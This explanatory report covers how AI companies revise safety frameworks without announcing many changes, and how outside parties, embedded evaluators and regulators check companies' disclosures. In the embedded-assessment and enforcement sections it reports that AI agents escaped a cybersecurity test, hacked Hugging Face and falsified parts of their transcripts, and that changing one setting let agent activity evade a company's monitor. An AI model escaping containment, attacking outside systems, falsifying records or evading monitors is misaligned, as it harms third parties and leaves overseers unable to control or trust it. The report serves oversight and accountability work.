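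In one of the five partially announced changes, Microsoft went from promising to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months to promising to do so every twelve. The changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader would know that the timetable had changed but not that the discussions could become less frequent.

A company can weaken a commitment and still announce the change fully. In its earlier framework, Meta promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, while its new framework allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta states this change clearly in its changelog. The silent revision rate measures how well a company describes its changes, whether or not they are good.

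### How much the companies' accounts leave out

The company gave an account of eight revisions, which contain 392 material changes. Readers could not identify 252 of these changes (64 percent) from the company's account under the strict standard, or 118 (30 percent) under the lenient one. Only the strict standard counts the 134 partially announced changes, about a third of the total, as unidentifiable.

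| Revision | Form of account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
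| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | List | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The rates depend on how finely the text is divided. If a sentence with three promises counts as three commitments, omitting it from a changelog counts as three silent changes. Zhu therefore recalculated the rates for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The figures for single commitments are more useful to someone who depends on a particular promise, while the section figures better describe how well the account covers the whole document.

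Leaving out xAI, which explained nothing, makes the overall rates look better. xAI's four revisions made 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

Zhu expected lists to be more informative than prose. The strict rate was 61 percent for lists and 70 percent for prose, but with only eight revisions the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates (rank correlation −0.58), but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. The paper's claim that more detailed lists leave less unexplained is plausible, but the data give it little support.

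A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, omits no changes. Anthropic has published one for five revisions of its framework. Zhu writes that this is five out of seven, but the paper's table lists eight revisions. The revision with the most changes in the study, from version 2.2 to 3.0, is one of the three without a redline. The prose announcement and supporting material for that revision total more than 14,000 words but omit 27 of its 86 material changes.

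Zhu tested one redline, for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision omitted one of the five and only partially announced another. But a redline also marks punctuation changes and doesn't show which edits matter. For two of the five changes, Anthropic didn't state in any of its documents whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

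The laws that now apply to these frameworks do not require such detail. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general summary can satisfy both, and proposes requiring a list of every material change with its direction. Zhu suggests that a redline would meet this requirement, but the tested redline shows that a company would also have to state the direction.

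### Weakened commitments

The twelve revisions made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The 230 include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, which count as weakened under Zhu's rules. Excluding those 54 from both counts lowers the share to 70 percent.

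The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's revision. If each of these counts as a strengthening, 48 percent of the changes weakened the frameworks. The evidence therefore supports the claim that companies loosened most of the existing commitments they changed, but it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. A new commitment can be more or less important than the one it replaces, and the study doesn't weigh commitments by importance.

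Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakened commitments went unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. For example, OpenAI weakened its promise to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The new version allows for third-party evaluation only at the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

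The difference is much smaller under the lenient standard, with 33 percent of weakened commitments and 30 percent of strengthened ones changed silently. Companies therefore left out both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague or misleading about a weakened commitment. For instance, Google DeepMind had illustrated its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. In the new version, it removed the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", but announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

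The evidence for the gap between 70 and 52 percent is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.022 suggests. That test treats every change as independent, but one vague changelog can affect dozens of changes. In a cruder comparison that counts each revision once, weakened commitments were harder to identify in seven of the eight revisions. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Several revisions also had only two or four strengthened commitments to compare.

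Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything. People who write changelogs may simply pay more attention to what they have added.

### A language model as first coder

A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding on all 710 records. It received both versions of a framework, the company's account, and written rules. For each record, it had to quote the documents and give a reason for its decision.

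Zhu worked alone and could not check everything with equal care. A search of the original texts confirmed every quotation in 2,130 checks, three for each record. This rules out invented quotations, but a model can quote a passage correctly and still misjudge what it means.

Zhu then reviewed 244 records individually, including every material change the model had marked as low confidence. Zhu revised four codes for the type of change and 56 for whether the company had announced it. Zhu accepted the other 466 records after a spot check of 45 found one error.

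Next, the same model coded all 710 records three more times without seeing the earlier codes. The runs agreed well with one another but less well with Zhu's reviewed codes, because they labelled many more changes as partially announced. Zhu re-examined all 249 records on which any run disagreed, had new instances of the model code them again, and settled the remaining differences. These steps changed the announcement codes of 125 records, far more than the spot check had suggested.

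The revisions lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, mainly because 84 changes moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate is therefore much more stable than the lenient rate, which depends on how generously a coder interprets a vague changelog.

The table shows chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent.

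| Comparison | All 710 records | Only records that required this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs with one another | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Repeat runs with Zhu's reviewed codes | 0.69 to 0.71 | – |
| Repeat runs with the final codes | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Two other Claude models with the final codes | – | 0.59 and 0.60 (33 records) |

The figures for all records are too favorable, because they include commitments that didn't change and revisions for which xAI published no account. The rise from about 0.70 to 0.85 is weak evidence that the final codes are right, because Zhu re-examined exactly the records on which the runs disagreed, and some of the notes cite the runs' codes to support a change.

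The last row is a better test, although it covers few records. Both of its values are below 0.667, the minimum that the measure's inventor recommends for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced. The difference between weakened and strengthened commitments depends on that distinction, so it is the least secure of the study's main findings. The coders agreed much more closely on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, with alphas of at least 0.92.

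Zhu was the only person who coded the records, and also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the result. Zhu acknowledges that the lack of an independent human coder is the study's most serious limitation. The published material includes a coding package that others could use to code the records independently.

All of the model coders were versions of Claude, which is developed by Anthropic, the company that made 165 of the 392 changes behind the main rates. Anthropic's strict rate was 62 percent, close to the 66 percent for the other companies combined. Its lenient rate was 24 percent, compared with 35 percent for the others. Anthropic may have written fuller accounts, or Claude may have coded them more generously. Using a model from another developer could help to settle this.

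The study also does not include a comparison with other industries. Companies that revise privacy policies or safety manuals may leave out just as much, so it is unclear whether a strict rate of 64 percent is unusually high.

### Edits without a new version

Companies sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. Most of the nine replaced files in Zhu's collection differ only in details like spelling or links. The exception is Meta's framework of February 2025, which had two material changes by late March. After one deletion, the framework covered only models that exceed the most capable ones available, and no longer those that match them. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could have different rules without knowing it.

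A changelog is also of little use if readers can't see the earlier text. Anthropic's separate document on how it complies with the law has a changelog that describes four versions. Zhu could find only the latest version on the site that hosts the document, so outsiders could not check the changelog's description of the previous three.

Continuous monitoring can catch such edits. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, the nonprofit's dashboard for tracking changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports the Midas Project's finding that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 commitments to the White House from its transparency pages, including a pledge to share information about managing AI risks. Other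 commitments stayed, such as those on AI-generated sexual abuse images.

The deletion shows why the date of a search matters, since researchers who visited the site a month apart could have recorded different disclosures. It does not prove that Anthropic stopped honouring the commitments. Zhu notes that Watchtower records individual edits but does not calculate a rate or test how consistently different people would classify them. It is therefore more useful for alerting readers to changes than for comparing companies, some of which may publish many more pages than others.

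## Checking whether published statements are true

A point in a transparency index shows only that a company made a statement, since scorers don't check the statement against the company's records. To test a statement, someone has to compare it with evidence the company did not select for publication. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
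| Outside estimate | Whether published figures are plausible and fit together | Failed runs, experiments, private contracts |
| Reproduction | Test results, if the code, prompts and model are available | Costs, training data, unpublished tests |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal systems, logs and staff accounts | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Legal investigation | Records that the company would not volunteer | Statements that no law covers |

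### One energy figure

An outsider can find a mismatch in Writer's report for the 2024 FMTI but can't tell from these figures what caused it. Running continuously for 74 days, the company's 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips would have used 1.8 million chip-hours, almost exactly twice the 910,000 it stated. Either one of the figures is wrong by a factor of two, or only about half the chips were running on average.

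Writer's electricity figure of 812 megawatt-hours could fit either 1.8 million or 910,000 chip-hours. At 1.8 million chip-hours, the average is about 446 watts per chip. Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 400 watts, so Writer could have calculated its figure from the rated power and added 12 percent for cooling. At 910,000 chip-hours, the average is about 892 watts per chip. That would fit a meter reading for whole servers, since an eight-chip A100 server can draw 6.5 kilowatts, or about 810 watts per chip, before cooling.

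An outsider can therefore tell that something needs explaining, but not which figure is wrong. They could find out quickly from the log of which chips ran when, the data centre's electricity meter or the bill for the hardware. Only such records would show whether the total includes runs that failed and had to be restarted.

### Outside estimates

The research group Epoch AI estimates the training computation of many models, including some whose developers publish no figure. Such estimates usually rely on one of two formulas:

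training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

training operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The parameters are the model's weights. The first formula includes a 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training adjusts the parameter.

Readers can test AI21 Labs' figures for its 2024 model with the first formula. The company reported 6 × 10²³ operations and 1.2 trillion tokens, which implies about 83 billion parameters if the model was trained on each token once. A published size far from that would mean at least one figure was wrong or needed explaining. For Writer's model, the second formula gives about 8 × 10²³ operations with the longer chip time and 4 × 10²³ with the shorter, assuming the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed.

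Some published figures are too vague for such a test. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 put the carbon emissions from training at 2 to 300 tonnes. Given the company's stated energy use, the low end implies almost carbon-free electricity and the high end implies roughly the average American grid. A range that wide is unlikely to be wrong, but it gives readers very little information.

Costs are harder to estimate. IBM divides its $10 million into $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to choose training settings, $2 million for the final training run, and $2 million for later training and experiments. An outsider could estimate the cost of the final run from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the market price of renting them. But IBM used its own cluster, so its figure also depends on how it spreads the price of the chips over their working life. Outsiders have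 little public evidence for checking the other $8 million.

Writer reports spending $7 to $8 million, with about $6 million on computing, $1.5 million on research and development, and nothing listed separately for data. Wan and colleagues treat this as a very different spending pattern from IBM's. The difference could also come from how the two companies categorize costs, and checking that would require their accounts.

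Outside estimates are weakest for the most important models. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models Epoch AI thinks used the most computation also disclose the least. Estimates that start from a company's own figures are also limited because they can reveal conflicts between those figures but can't detect false figures that are consistent with each other.

### Repeating a company's tests

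Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI published results of capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Outsiders testing a closed model also have to use whichever version the company currently offers. Amazon, Mistral and xAI are among the companies that don't disclose how they number and retire versions, so a result that differs from the published one might only reflect a change in the model.

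A successful repeat confirms the score but doesn't show that it reflects the model's ability. If the model had seen the test questions during training, both runs would produce the same inflated result. Repeating the training would be a more thorough check, but IBM is the only company that released the code for it. By IBM's figures, the final training run alone would cost about $2 million.

### Evaluators inside the company

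In an embedded assessment, a developer gives independent evaluators about the same access to its systems, staff and documents as its employees have, usually in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026) compare this with nuclear power, where the American regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant. They argue that some safety claims depend on a company's live systems, and that a remote evaluator can't easily tell whether a copy of those systems matches the real ones.

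The first such assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. For example, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitor ignored it. Anthropic fixed another within a day. A company could therefore sincerely state that it monitors its agents, and earn credit for saying so, even though the statement is partly wrong.

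METR included these findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

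The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could remove private information about themselves. METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also withdraw without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions.

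The second embedded assessment took place after OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the team evaluated, so even internal records can be unreliable.

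OpenAI chose which dates the investigation would cover and could remove any private information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before publication. Checking that report was outside the agreed scope, so the investigation gave the public a second account of the attack but did not audit OpenAI's.

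Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have continuous access and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely look bad, and evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication. These clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would then see only the reports that companies were willing to release. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

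The two assessments covered agent monitoring and a security incident, not training data, energy use or cost. Evaluators with suitable access could check those too, but the developer would have to agree.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In an official template, they list the main kinds of data, the large public datasets, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content collected from the web. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The summary doesn't show whether a particular book is in the data. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. According to the act's preamble, the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, should monitor compliance without checking the training data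 work by work for copyright.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, AI developers send information mostly to the regulator. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must give the AI Office their safety frameworks and each update and, with some exceptions, must use independent outside evaluators. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing their model documentation. An index of public disclosures may therefore miss much of what the regulator knows.

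California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, deals with truth more directly. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. As enacted, it requires them to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
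- publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Zhu found that companies leave many changes to their frameworks unexplained, and notes that the act does not define a "material modification".

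SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to a false figure for energy use or training cost. Neither law requires an independent audit of everything a company publishes. Illinois's SB 315 comes closer, because it requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules.

### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

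The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. One set of questions covered safety. The other covered copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at companies that had not published training-data summaries or had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The enforcement reported up to early December consisted of questions, with no fines.

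Outsiders can't sue under California's SB 53, but they can point out possible violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. Outsiders can notice a missing document, but they usually need internal records to show that a published one is false.

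The state can obtain such records. In late September, California's Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI about incidents involving the company's models, including the Hugging Face attack, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A lawsuit followed in November, which the office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

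California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The allegations are unproven, but they concern a gap between a company's public assurances and its practice, which an index can't measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

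The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, even without a law on AI disclosure. It can subpoena a company's records, but a subpoena does not mean the agency has found that the company lied.

Legal investigations can also make companies more reluctant to give evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point out that courts can order the disclosure of information collected in an audit. An American court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for an assessment may thus create evidence against itself that would not exist if it had refused.

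### Trade secrets and security

Companies argue that detailed disclosures help competitors and attackers. Wan and colleagues respond to the security argument by pointing to the FMTI's indicator on protecting model weights from theft. They believe a company can earn the point for this indicator with little or no loss of security, and note that Anthropic and Google both earned it, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

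This reply is convincing for that indicator, which covers only what measures a company uses, but less convincing for the detail needed to check whether the measures work. If METR had published the setting that disabled Anthropic's monitoring before Anthropic fixed the problem, anyone able to change that setting could have avoided the monitor. Charnock and colleagues likewise accept that details such as access controls and the configuration of test environments are sensitive. But this is a reason to show such details only to vetted evaluators under secure conditions, not to withhold them from everyone outside the company.

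The trade-secret argument is harder to judge because outsiders can't see what a company is protecting. IBM and Writer published their costs and training computation, but IBM's figures describe a model with only 8 billion parameters. A company with one of the most advanced models may have more to lose by publishing such figures. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. They argue that evaluators under strong restrictions of this kind could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a competitor.

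Under SB 53, a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes. But it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and an investigator can later compare the published version with the original.
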